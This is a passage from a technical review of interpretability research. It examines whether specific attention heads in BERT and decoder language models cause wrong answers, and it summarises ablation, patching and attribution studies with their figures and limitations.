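That comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because heads in the early layers were unlikely to make either list. Even if only the 196 heads in layers 20 to 26 were eligible, chance would produce an average overlap of only about half a head, so the overlap is real. It is still unclear whether six is high or low for two sets of answers from the same model. One test would be to split the right answers into random halves, make a list from each, and count the shared heads. A count of nine, for example, would mean that wrong answers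 differ noticeably from right ones, whereas a count of six would mean that this measure shows no difference.

Li and colleagues then examined the outputs of two of the main answer-writing heads when the model was wrong. They multiplied each output by the model's output matrix and ranked the whole vocabulary by the resulting scores. On average, the wrong token ranked 2.47 and the right token 4.33, so these heads promoted both candidates, with the wrong one slightly ahead. This seems to fit better with the late heads passing on the result of an earlier competition between the candidates than with a separate group of heads producing errors.

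### Removing the heads that favour the error

To look earlier in the model, Li and colleagues set each head's output to zero at every token position and measured how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell. This also captures indirect effects, so it can detect a head that prepares information for later heads. They ran the test separately on right and wrong predictions and looked at roughly the top 2% of heads for each.

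Ten heads, eight in the first layer and two in the fourth, were essential to both right and wrong predictions. Removing any one of them reduced the probability of the original prediction almost to zero. Li and colleagues call these basic heads. The other heads that supported right predictions were almost entirely different from those that supported wrong ones.

The difference between the lists is weak evidence by itself. Two random groups of ten heads out of 784 have no head in common about 88% of the time, so a noisy measurement would also produce separate lists. The case for separate heads depends on what happens when someone removes them.

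When the model had been wrong, removing any one of four heads that supported wrong predictions raised the probability of the right token by about 0.6 on average. Since removing one head was usually enough to correct the error, many of these errors must have needed all four. Three of the four are in the first layer, where a head can use only each token's identity and position because no earlier layer has combined words into phrases. Errors in interpreting a sentence therefore can't originate in those three, but they may supply something that later components misuse in these contexts.

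Li and colleagues repeated the removals on new samples of 100 wrong and 300 right predictions, for the parity puzzle and for multiplication. Removing one head often corrected the wrong predictions and left the right ones unchanged. This is a much better test than those in most studies of errors, because it uses new examples and checks whether the removal spoils right answers.

Still, the effect may be less specific to errors than it seems, for two reasons. First, the researchers selected the heads because removing them made the wrong token less probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so some other token had to become more probable, and when the probabilities were close, it would often be the right one. Second, the model was less certain when it was wrong. A disturbance of a given size will reverse more close decisions than clear ones, so removing the heads could seem to target errors for that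 reason alone.

Neither point explains the whole result. Removing a basic head also made the wrong token less probable without making the right token more probable. And if errors occurred only because the right token was a close second, the model could correct them by discarding its first choice and picking again from the rest. When Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy hardly improved on the parity puzzle and fell substantially on multiplication and a coding task.

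After removing a head, Li and colleagues measured again which heads supported the corrected predictions. Of the top 15, 14 were also on the list for predictions that had been right from the start. The ten basic heads could account for most of those matches if they are among the 15, so the figure probably overstates the similarity. As expected, the right token also rose in the output of the answer-writing heads and the wrong one fell. The researchers concluded that the model still has the means to reach the right answer when it makes an error, but that other heads suppress them.

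Finally, they built a system that removes heads while the model is writing. It starts with a fixed list of eight to ten candidate heads for each model, chosen because they contribute to several kinds of error. When the model is very uncertain about the next token, a small language model reads the text so far and selects three heads from the list. The system removes each of these in turn and takes a majority vote on the next token. In another version, the researchers gave the system the exact positions of the errors. These are the average accuracies on the seven tasks, with 100 problems per task:

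| Model | Unchanged | Heads removed when the model is uncertain | Heads removed at known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

For Qwen2.5, the automatic version eliminated about 12% of the wrong answers, and the version with known error positions eliminated about a third. Accuracy rose most on the parity puzzle, from 48.3% to 60.4% with the automatic version and 81.2% with known error positions. LLaMA3 got no multiplication problems right in any version, so it may have had no suppressed right answers to recover there.

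Choosing the head according to the text worked better than choosing at random. For Qwen2.5, removing the head picked by the small model corrected the error 79.6% of the time on the kinds of task it had trained on, and 53.4% of the time on two new tasks. For LLaMA3, the figures were 80.8% and 35.5%. The head responsible therefore varies with the input, even among the ten heads the researchers had already shortlisted. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that it is difficult to correct mistakes by adjusting parameters directly.

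### The same heads with a weaker effect

Another way to compare right and wrong answers is to ask the same question in different ways. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues did this with 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the opposite of a word. They gave 13 decoder models either an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or a few examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at naming opposites varied by up to a factor of four on the same set of words, depending on the prompt.

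Yang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the model's output matrix, as Li and colleagues did, and took the ten highest-ranked words. Some heads produced words that described the task. For the capital of Japan, a head in layer 16 gave "cities" and "towns" with both styles of prompt. They called a head a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, at least one of its top ten words was on a list prepared for the task. Other heads, which they called retrieval heads, produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

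For prompts that led to right answers, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. To check that the heads did the same job in both styles, the researchers recorded their average outputs on one kind of prompt and patched them into a prompt that contained only "Japan:", which gives no hint of the task. The model then named the capital more often, and it made little difference whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs recorded from prompts about Japan's currency did not have the same effect, although the currency task uses some of the same heads. Depending on the task, the patched heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

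Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of the shared heads, and the output vectors of those heads were shorter on average. Adding examples to a prompt had the opposite effect. For 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the length of their outputs.

Some of this difference could come from how the researchers chose the heads. They looked for heads that were consistently active when the model was right, and heads chosen that way will tend to look less active on any other set of prompts. A difficult word could also weaken the heads and separately cause the error. The patching results are better evidence. Yang and colleagues took prompts that had failed and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with a scaled-up average from successful prompts. The model then answered some of the failed prompts correctly, and more retrieval heads produced the right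 answer and gave it a higher score. In those cases, the weak effect of the lexical task heads at least partly caused the error.

However, only some of the failed prompts recovered, and scaling could make the patched signal stronger than any the model produces by itself. Scaling too far is harmful. In a test with programming languages, moderately strengthening the "Python" heads made a model write Python instead of JavaScript 90% of the time, but strengthening them further made it just repeat the word "Python".

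Yang and colleagues also looked at which task the model performs instead when the right one is weak. One prompt read "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name a product's producer, so the answer should be "Dodge". But Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so that example could equally pair a product with its country. The model answered "America". In prompts with this ambiguous example, the heads for the producer task were fewer and weaker than in matched prompts without it, and the heads for the country task were stronger. Yang and colleagues describe this evidence as initial.

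The finding that the heads are the same depends on the definition of a lexical task head. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds and word lists involve judgement, and that a head may represent a task in a form that doesn't translate into words. They also cite earlier work on function vectors, another way a model represents a task. That work found mostly separate heads for instructions and for examples. A single head can also represent different tasks. The layer-16 head that produced "cities" for capitals produced "companies" when the task was to name a producer.

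### What to expect in BERT

Dong and colleagues' results best fit the view that right and wrong answers use the same heads with different input, although their claim is about parameters in general. Yang and colleagues' results mostly support the view that the same heads produce a weaker signal for wrong answers, though a competing group of heads takes over in some ambiguous prompts. In Li and colleagues' results, right and wrong predictions mostly share the late heads that write the answer but differ in several of the earlier heads that they depend on.

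These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model's parameters don't change between one question and the next, so when a head has a weaker effect, or an effect only in errors, the cause must be something in the input. It is therefore more useful to ask where the difference between a right and a wrong answer first appears, and whether it appears in the same place for many errors. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that a few early heads can make that difference, but their evidence comes from decoder models with fewer than ten billion parameters, tested on artificial tasks with long chains of steps. Of the three studies, only Dong and colleagues' includes BERT.

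There is reason to expect right and wrong answers to share late heads in BERT, because it scores candidates such as "Anna" and "Peter" at their own positions, and each head operates at all positions at once. A decoder instead adds the evidence for every candidate to a single vector, from which it predicts the next token. If a late head in BERT raises the start score of any person when the question begins with "who", it will support "Anna" when BERT is right and "Peter" when it is wrong. That head would be near the top of both lists even though it doesn't help BERT choose between the two.

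A better comparison would rank heads by how much they change the gap between the two names' start scores. If a head adds 1.2 to the score of "Anna" and 1.1 to that of "Peter", it contributes a lot to whichever answer BERT gives but changes the gap by only 0.1. A head that adds nothing to "Anna" and 0.8 to "Peter" would be a more likely source of the error, although it would rank lower on a list of heads that support the chosen answer.

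The comparison also depends on which right answers are included, because the deletion test by Chaturvedi and colleagues suggests that many of them come from shortcuts. A shortcut such as choosing the first person in the passage produces right and wrong answers through the same heads, so including those answers would make the overlap look larger than it is for questions that BERT answers from the evidence. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only right answers that change when the supporting sentence changes. In the example, they would keep the question only if BERT switches to "Peter" when the passage becomes "Anna had broken the clock that Peter repaired." Anna still comes first in that passage, so the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

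## Do heads keep the same role from one task to another?

Suppose a researcher ranks BERT's heads by how much each one changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names on a few hundred "who" questions, and one head consistently shifts the gap towards the wrong name. That head might explain many of the errors on those questions, but it would explain errors on "when" questions, or in a task such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, only if it has the same role there. Some researchers have tested this by describing what each head attends to and checking whether the description holds elsewhere. Others have measured how much each head matters to each task and compared the results. The two approaches give different answers because a head can keep attending to the same kind of word while its effect on the answer changes.

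### Grouping heads by what they attend to

The question about Anna and Peter depends on grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT-base on such relations, using Wall Street Journal sentences whose grammatical structure was known. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's guess and counted how often it was right. They compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, because related words are often neighbours.

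One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs, such as "clock" to "repaired", 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word at the best fixed distance. Another head in that layer linked words like "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time. Answering "Who repaired the clock?" depends more on linking the verb to its subject, which the best head did only 58.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for always picking the next word. A head in layer 5 linked later mentions of a person or thing to earlier ones 65% of the time.

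No single head was good at grammar in general. The best one found 34.5% of all links, not much more than the simple rule's 26.3%. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier that combined the attention weights of all the heads with information about the words. It found 77% of the links, so the heads together hold far more grammatical information than any one of them.

Some heads were the best at identifying several relations. A head in layer 4 was the best at linking adjectives to nouns and auxiliary verbs such as "had" to main verbs. In both cases the word to find usually comes just after the current one, so the head may be doing one simple thing that grammarians classify as different relations.

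Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and also tested whether any single head could parse a whole sentence. They treated each head's attention weights as the strengths of possible links between words and used a standard algorithm to find the strongest set of links that forms a tree. The best heads in BERT-large again found objects well (86.4%, against 40.5% for a fixed distance) and subjects less well (60.7%, against 40.4%). But no head produced trees much better than those from a rule that links each word to its neighbour, even though the algorithm was given the correct root. Htut and colleagues concluded that some heads in these models specialise in particular relations, but that no single head handles all of them.

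Their results also give a first indication of what fine-tuning does. Training BERT-large to judge whether sentences are grammatical barely changed the accuracies. Training it on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, lowered the accuracy for objects to 83.0% and raised the accuracy for clauses that act as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. That increase probably represents only four more correct answers out of 27, since all the accuracies for this relation are multiples of 1/27. Each accuracy is for whichever head did best in that model, so the results don't show whether the same head was best before and after fine-tuning.

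Grammar describes only part of what heads do. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues sorted the 384 heads of BERT-large by distance instead. From 1,000 SQuAD examples, they calculated 21 numbers for each head: the average attention from a token to itself, to each of four special tokens (the opening marker, the separator, the comma and the full stop), and to tokens in each of 16 distance ranges. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar numbers, to divide the heads into four groups. The user of k-means sets the number of groups, and Guan and colleagues chose four because a plot of the heads showed four clusters, and because three or five gave patterns that people couldn't interpret.

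They then took a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD and either set the attention weights of a whole group of heads to zero or spread them evenly over all tokens. The unchanged model was 82.9% accurate.

| What the heads mainly attend to | Share of heads | Accuracy with weights at zero | Accuracy with weights spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant tokens, broadly | about 26% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
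| Nearby tokens | about 26% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Both distant and special tokens | about 34% | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Special tokens | about 13% | 81.4% | 53.2% |

The first two groups each contain about a hundred heads, so their size can't explain why removing one lowers the score by 3 points and removing the other lowers it by 78. BERT evidently relies heavily on the heads that attend to nearby tokens.

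The last row is odd because setting these heads' weights to zero hardly changes the score, but spreading them evenly lowers it by almost 30 points. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to separators as a way of doing nothing, which would explain the difference. When the weights are spread evenly, a head that had been idle adds an average of the whole input to every token. Even weights are therefore not a fully neutral replacement, which matters for some of the ablation results below.

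### Heads with several roles

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected that each research group had its own rule for assigning roles, and that a few unusual sentences can inflate a head's average. They proposed a single measure for every role. For each token, they list the tokens that a head with a given role ought to attend to, and call this list the role's sieve. If the input has n tokens, a head's score at that token is

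score = n × (total attention to the sieve / number of tokens in the sieve).

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. In the 17-token example, suppose a head at "clock" gives "repaired" a weight of 0.30 and the two separators an average weight of 0.20. It scores 17 × 0.30 = 5.1 for linking objects to verbs and 17 × 0.20 = 3.4 for attending to separators.

Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on four tasks: QNLI, which is based on SQuAD and asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; QQP and MRPC, which both ask whether two texts mean the same; and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They assigned a role to a head only if its mean score over 1,000 inputs was significantly above 3 at the 5% level. The tests were mostly clear-cut, with only 1.8% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.95.

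On average, 73% of the heads had the role of attending to the opening marker or the separators, and 9% had no role. Many heads had more than one role. Between 42% and 89% of the heads that followed grammatical relations also attended to nearby tokens, depending on the task. One head in the QNLI model qualified for eight of the nine detailed roles that Pande and colleagues defined, while another in the same layer only attended to separators.

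The high number of roles is partly due to the threshold. In an input of 128 tokens, an even share of attention is about 0.8%, so a head needs to give the right verb only about 2.3% to reach a score of 3. It could qualify for several roles and still direct most of its attention elsewhere. Still, the finding makes it risky to call a head "the object head" and assume that removing it affects only objects.

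The distribution of roles also varied between tasks. Heads with several roles were most common in the middle layers for QNLI, MRPC and SST-2, but in the early layers for QQP. The difference between QQP and MRPC is surprising because the tasks are so similar. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) also found a difference between these two tasks in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, when they trained an image classifier to sort pictures of attention weights. The share of heads with irregular patterns that depended on the input was at most 32% for MRPC and at most 61% for QQP.

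Fine-tuning mostly affects the model's last layers. Pande and colleagues found little change in average scores in the first eight layers. In the last four, attention to separators fell and attention to other tokens in the same sentence rose. If heads attend to separators when they are inactive, fine-tuning seems to activate some of them. Kovaleva and colleagues compared attention weights before and after fine-tuning and found the largest changes in the last two layers for six of their seven tasks.

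Guan and colleagues likewise report that many heads stayed in the same group after fine-tuning, but some in the highest layers changed. Their SQuAD model had more top-layer heads combining distant and special tokens than their MRPC and MNLI models. They attribute this to how the tasks use the model's output. Extractive question answering uses the final vectors of all tokens, while the other two tasks use only the opening marker's. A late head that favours "Peter" in a SQuAD model may therefore have no counterpart in a BERT model that classifies sentence pairs, even if both began as the same pre-trained model.

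### Which heads matter for which task

A head can have a clear role and still be unnecessary for a task. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads in pre-trained BERT-base that linked words belonging to the same event, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Such links should help BERT answer questions about who did what. Yet disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the seven tasks they tested. None of those tasks was extractive question answering, so the two heads might still matter there.

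They then disabled each of the 144 heads in turn by spreading its attention evenly. For every task, disabling at least one head improved the score, and the largest gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small task similar to MNLI, but disabling a whole layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.2 points on QNLI and MNLI.

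Luck may explain much of these gains, which weakens the evidence that some heads do more harm than good and that the harmful heads differ by task. RTE's validation set has 277 examples, so 3.2 points is about nine of them, and 1.2 points on MRPC's 408 is about five. Kovaleva and colleagues also report the best result out of 144 heads or 12 layers, without confirming the choice on separate examples. The largest gains came from the smallest test sets, as we would expect if luck played a large part. On MRPC and RTE, even disabling a random head improved the score on average. Picking the best head can't explain that, though the unchanged model may have missed a few examples by chance.

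One of their results shows more clearly a role carrying over between tasks. The models for STS-B and RTE relied on the same two heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4, and both heads attended to words that appeared in both sentences. Matching words is a reasonable strategy for both tasks. It could also help a model answer questions about a passage, because the sentence with the answer often repeats words from the question. But it could cause errors when a different sentence repeats more of them. Such a head might have contributed to BERT's wrong answer "lectures", which van Aken and colleagues attributed to matching the question to the wrong sentence, but nobody has tested that connection.

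Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, measured how far the heads that matter on one set of texts also matter on another. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, set the output of each head to zero in turn, and recorded the change in accuracy on two validation sets, one with the same genres of text as the training data and one with different genres. The changes on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one set tended to matter most on the other. A translation model gave a similar result on two collections of French translations.

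A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one set account for a quarter of the variation in the effects on the other. That is fairly good, since most heads have almost no effect and much of the variation among them must be noise. The result supports the claim that a head's importance on a given task partly carries over to a different kind of text. Michel and colleagues go further and call the important heads "universally" important, but both sets test the same task.

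They also showed that most heads matter little individually. They could remove about 40% of BERT's heads without a noticeable loss, and reducing any single layer to its best head lowered the score by less than one point. These are net effects, though, so a head that causes some errors and prevents just as many would look unimportant.

In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) compared tasks using attribution instead of ablation. They applied integrated gradients, which Ramnath and colleagues used on words, to the links between words, to measure how much each link contributed to the probability of the right answer. They measured a head's importance by taking the largest value among its links in each example and averaging over 200 examples. In a check of the method, removing heads with high attribution values damaged the model more than removing heads with large attention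 weights.

RTE, MRPC and MNLI all require comparing two sentences, and heads that were important for one were generally important for the others. The important heads for SST-2 were different from those for RTE and MRPC. Hao and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning uses the same subset of heads for similar tasks. Input format may partly explain this pattern, because an SST-2 input has only one sentence, so a head that compares two sentences cannot do so there.

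So heads that were important for a task have stayed important across different texts, and across tasks that involve the same kind of comparison. Neither test included SQuAD, so it would be rash to assume the same there. A shared format can't fully explain the overlap, because two quite different tasks in GPT-2 shared most of their important heads. Hao and colleagues measured importance for the right answer, so heads that push towards a wrong one could still be specific to each task.

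### The same head on different sentences

A head's attention pattern can also change within a task, depending on the sentence. McGee and Blank (2024) asked in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models* whether heads that follow a grammatical relation respond only to grammar. They picked the best head for each of four relations in BERT-base and each of three in a small version of GPT-2. The BERT heads for subjects and direct objects appear to be the same two that Clark and colleagues found.

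For each relation, McGee and Blank wrote 50 pairs of sentences, each with a plausible and an implausible version. For example, "The surfer at the beach rescued a swimmer" became "The beach at the surfer rescued a swimmer". The first noun is the subject of "rescued" in both versions, so a head sensitive only to grammar would link that noun to the verb equally strongly in both.

The link was weaker in the implausible sentences in six of the seven cases, all except BERT's head for indirect objects. Each implausible sentence contained a lure, a word that would make sense in the relation but doesn't belong there grammatically, such as "surfer" as the one who rescued somebody. Attention between the lure and the other word in the relation increased in four of the seven cases. For direct objects, the heads in both models gave the lure more attention than the real object in the implausible sentences.

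This wrong dependency comes from a head that finds the right link in more than 80% of ordinary sentences. The error probably occurs because word vectors in these layers already contain information about meaning from earlier layers, so the head's queries and keys can't depend on grammar alone. In a passage that says "The patient examined the doctor", such a head might link "examined" to "doctor" as its subject, and BERT might then answer "Who did the examining?" with "the doctor". The same tendency would help on most passages, where doctors examine patients.

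McGee and Blank point out that the implausible combinations were also rarer in the training data, so the heads may be responding to predictability rather than plausibility. They suggest testing sentences that make sense but contain an unexpected word, such as a guide who shows a visitor "a cyanotype". The distinction matters less for question answering, because an unusual but true statement in a passage would be at risk in either case. A bigger limitation is that they measured only attention weights and did not test whether the weaker links changed the models' predictions.

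### Newer tests on decoder models

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) examined whether the same head can help with one kind of question and hinder another. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, they removed single heads from four decoder models and gave each altered model 500 maths problems from seven subjects. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16 points. Removing a head in layer 21 raised accuracy on geometry from 49% to 61%, but lowered it on precalculus from 66% to 59%.

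The test set contains 41 geometry problems and 56 precalculus problems, so the second removal gained five right answers in one subject and lost four in the other. With dozens of heads and seven subjects, some removals would look this good by chance. A small disturbance also has many chances to change the final answer when a model writes out a long solution. A few heads mattered for every subject. Removing one of these, in the first layer, brought accuracy close to zero in several of the models.

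Nguyen and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing because it used separate problems for testing. They trained a system on 1,500 problems from each of two datasets to predict, from a problem's wording, which heads to remove. They then allowed several attempts per problem, each with a different head removed, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. For nearly every number of attempts, their system did better than removing heads at random or sampling several answers from the unchanged model. Which head to remove therefore seems to depend on the question in a partly predictable way. Li and colleagues found much the same when a small language model chose which heads to remove based on the text.

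In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) changed what heads attend to instead of removing them. To translate "it" into German, a model needs the gender of the German noun that the word stands for, which may be in an earlier sentence. The researchers forced one head at a time to give 99% of its attention to the relevant word, then checked whether the model more often ranked the correct translation above versions with one wrong word.

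To do this, they raise the score for the relevant word before the softmax and leave the other scores alone. In the earlier example of a head at "who", the scores for "Anna", "Peter" and "clock" were 2, 1 and 0. Giving "Anna" 99% of the attention would mean raising her score from 2 to

ln(0.99 / 0.01 × (e¹ + e⁰)) ≈ 5.9.

Testing every head on every link this way takes thousands of runs even for a small model. Maka and colleagues therefore used gradients to select the most promising combinations, which cut the computation by more than 96%. This let them study four models, four language directions and 50 phenomena, including gender and levels of formality.

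Maka and colleagues distinguish between heads that attend to a link, heads whose attention to the link the model needs, and heads that would improve the model if they attended to the link more. Some heads improved translation when the researchers made them attend to any of several different links, and the researchers call these general-purpose heads. The average attention a head gave to a link was not a reliable sign of the head's effect on performance. Khan and colleagues found a similar result for the heads of Laya.

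The method could be useful for studying BERT's errors. If BERT wrongly answers "Peter", a researcher could force each head in turn to link "Anna" to "repaired" and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the head can carry the missing information, but not that it caused the error, since a general-purpose head might repair mistakes that began elsewhere.

### What changing roles mean for explaining errors

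A general explanation of errors by attention heads would need a group of heads that pushes towards wrong answers in task after task. The evidence makes such a group unlikely, at least in the upper layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers most, and they are also where BERT turns what it knows about a passage into scores for possible answers. Heads in the lower layers are more likely to keep attending to the same things, but their effect still depends on what the later layers do with the result. (Copies of a model trained from different random starting points can differ in their heads as well, so even the same task may not give the same list twice.)

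A list of harmful heads from MNLI is therefore a poor guide to which heads are harmful on SQuAD. Such a list is more likely to transfer between two reading tasks that both require marking a span in a passage. Evidence from Michel and colleagues suggests that it is also more likely to transfer between two datasets for the same task.

Within a single task, a small group of heads could still cause many errors, and those errors can be very regular. Hao and colleagues took the word patterns that contributed most to BERT's decisions on MNLI and inserted them into other examples. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, adding one pattern to the first sentence lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 0.8%. The experiment changed the words and not the heads, so many heads may have contributed to these errors.

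An explanation of errors within a task would also have to include the conditions under which a head causes them. "This head causes errors" is unlikely to hold even for all of SQuAD, because the behavior of the heads McGee and Blank studied depended so much on the sentence. A claim such as "this head links the verb to the wrong person when the passage describes something unusual" is narrower and easier to test. If it is right, ablating the head should fix errors on new passages of that kind but fix few or none on ordinary passages with the same grammar. On those ordinary passages, ablation may well make some right answers wrong.

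## In which cases has an error been traced to a few heads?

The clearest successes come from four studies of decoder models on tasks much narrower than SQuAD. In each, researchers corrected errors by changing what a few heads do, much as Li and colleagues did for multi-step problems. These studies are the best evidence that a few heads can determine whether an answer is right. In two of them, though, the heads that researchers changed probably did not cause the errors, and the fourth study has serious problems.

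### Choosing between three colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a decoder with 384 heads. In the names task, a text mentions Matthew and Robert and then continues "Robert gave a ring to". The right continuation is "Matthew", the name the text hasn't repeated, and the model preferred it to "Robert" every time. In the colours task, a text lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

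Merullo and colleagues looked for the important heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets only selected later components respond to the copied output. This makes it possible to measure how much one head affects the queries of another. They started with the heads that act directly on the output, then worked backwards, finding the heads that influence those, and so on. The result is a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task.

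In the names task, early heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads in the middle layers pass this information to later heads, called mover heads, which makes them attend less to "Robert". Mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they copy "Matthew". Another head, the negative mover head, attends to "Robert" and lowers its score directly.

The colours task uses most of the same heads. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) matter for both tasks. The main difference is how the mover heads find the right word. In the colours task, three other heads bring the name of the object from the question to the last token, which directs the mover heads to a colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked those three heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, while blocking the same attention in random heads from those layers left it at about 50%.

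The inhibition heads were active in the colours task too, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token, which probably means it was idle. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no right answer became wrong. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

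This is a large effect for four heads, but the intervention requires knowing the right answer in order to identify the two wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not a usable repair. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers would help regardless of what had caused the error. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because their effect went mostly through the mover heads. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right one roughly tripled. The mover heads evidently respond to the inhibition heads' signal in the same way in both tasks.

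The inhibition heads may not have caused the errors. When the researchers replaced those heads' usual outputs with outputs from another example, the gap between the right and wrong colours improved by only 1% to 3%. This means the heads did little harm, although they didn't help the model choose the right colour. Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use. If so, the error starts earlier, even though the four heads are a good place to correct it.

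A different head in GPT-2 Medium, one of the mover heads, fits the hypothesis better. It responds too strongly to the word "brown" and promotes it even when the word appears only in the worked example before the question. Merullo and colleagues attribute a large share of the errors to this head, based on what it attends to and which words its output promotes.

How much of the circuit is reused depends on the task and the model. A task about capital cities shared only a quarter of its components with the other two. In GPT-2 Large, the tasks about names and colours shared five of their ten most important heads. In GPT-2 XL they shared none of the top ten, although several heads had the same function in both tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this work and a later test with reworded prompts, and concludes that circuits can be reused but that nobody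 should assume they will be in a new setting.

A circuit that reproduces a model's right answers can also leave out heads that contribute to its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether circuits give the same wrong answers as the full model. On the names task, a circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's errors. After Zhang restored some of the omitted heads, it reproduced 75.1% of errors on separate examples, while its agreement with the model's right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads helped less. This is good evidence that heads outside the usual circuit contribute to errors.

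### Questions built on a false fact

If someone asks why the film *Dazed and Confused* came out in 1992, a good answer points out that it came out in 1993. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, studied how two versions of Llama 2 respond to such questions. They first asked directly for each fact and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then put a false version of each fact into question templates, four about films and four about prizes. The larger model, with 13 billion parameters, gave every film fact correctly when asked directly, but corrected the false date in only 24.3% of the questions.

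To find the heads responsible, the researchers added a sentence after each question for the model to complete with the true fact. They ran the model once on the original text and once with the false part of the question replaced by a placeholder such as "XX". Then they reran the original text, replacing one head's output with its output from the placeholder run and keeping all other heads at their original values. If the score for the true fact rose, that head had been passing on harmful information from the false part. They listed the heads that often had a large effect, most of which were in the first half of the model.

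The repair sets the output of these heads to zero, but only at the tokens that state the false fact. These are the percentages of questions where the answer contained the true fact:

| Model and topic | Heads restrained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |

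The five heads are about 0.5% of the 7B model's 1,024. Restraining random heads instead left its accuracy on films at 46.2%. The five heads therefore helped to cause many of the errors, which is more than the colours study shows for its inhibition heads. But the repair removed about 58% of the errors in the best of the four rows and 21% in the worst, so most of the errors about prizes must have other causes or require restraining more heads.

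Yuan and colleagues also tested whether heads selected on questions about prizes would work on questions about films. In the 7B model, heads selected on any of the four prize templates raised accuracy on films to about 77%, as high as heads selected on films did. In the 13B model, accuracy on films ranged from 38% to 63%, depending on which prize template was used to select the heads. Two of the four sets of heads left accuracy at 5% or less on the two hardest film templates, while another set did better overall than the heads selected on films.

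The transfer is probably narrower than it looks. In Yuan and colleagues' examples, the false part is a year for both topics, such as the year of a film's release or of a Nobel Prize. The two heads whose attention they plotted mostly attend to neighbouring tokens, which they take to mean that the heads ignore the connection between the film and the false date. But such a head would presumably attend to neighbouring tokens when the date is true as well. It may help the model combine the digits of a year, in which case restraining it would reduce the influence of any date in the question.

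All the questions behind these accuracies have false premises, and a model that pays less attention to dates might start correcting people who are right. Testing questions with true dates would help to settle this. The scoring is also lenient, since an answer counts as right if it contains the true year anywhere. Asked about *Dazed and Confused*, the unchanged model mentioned 1976, 1991 and 1992, and an answer with that many dates could include the right one by accident. The example answers do suggest real corrections, though. With the heads restrained, the model said the film came out in 1993, not 1992.

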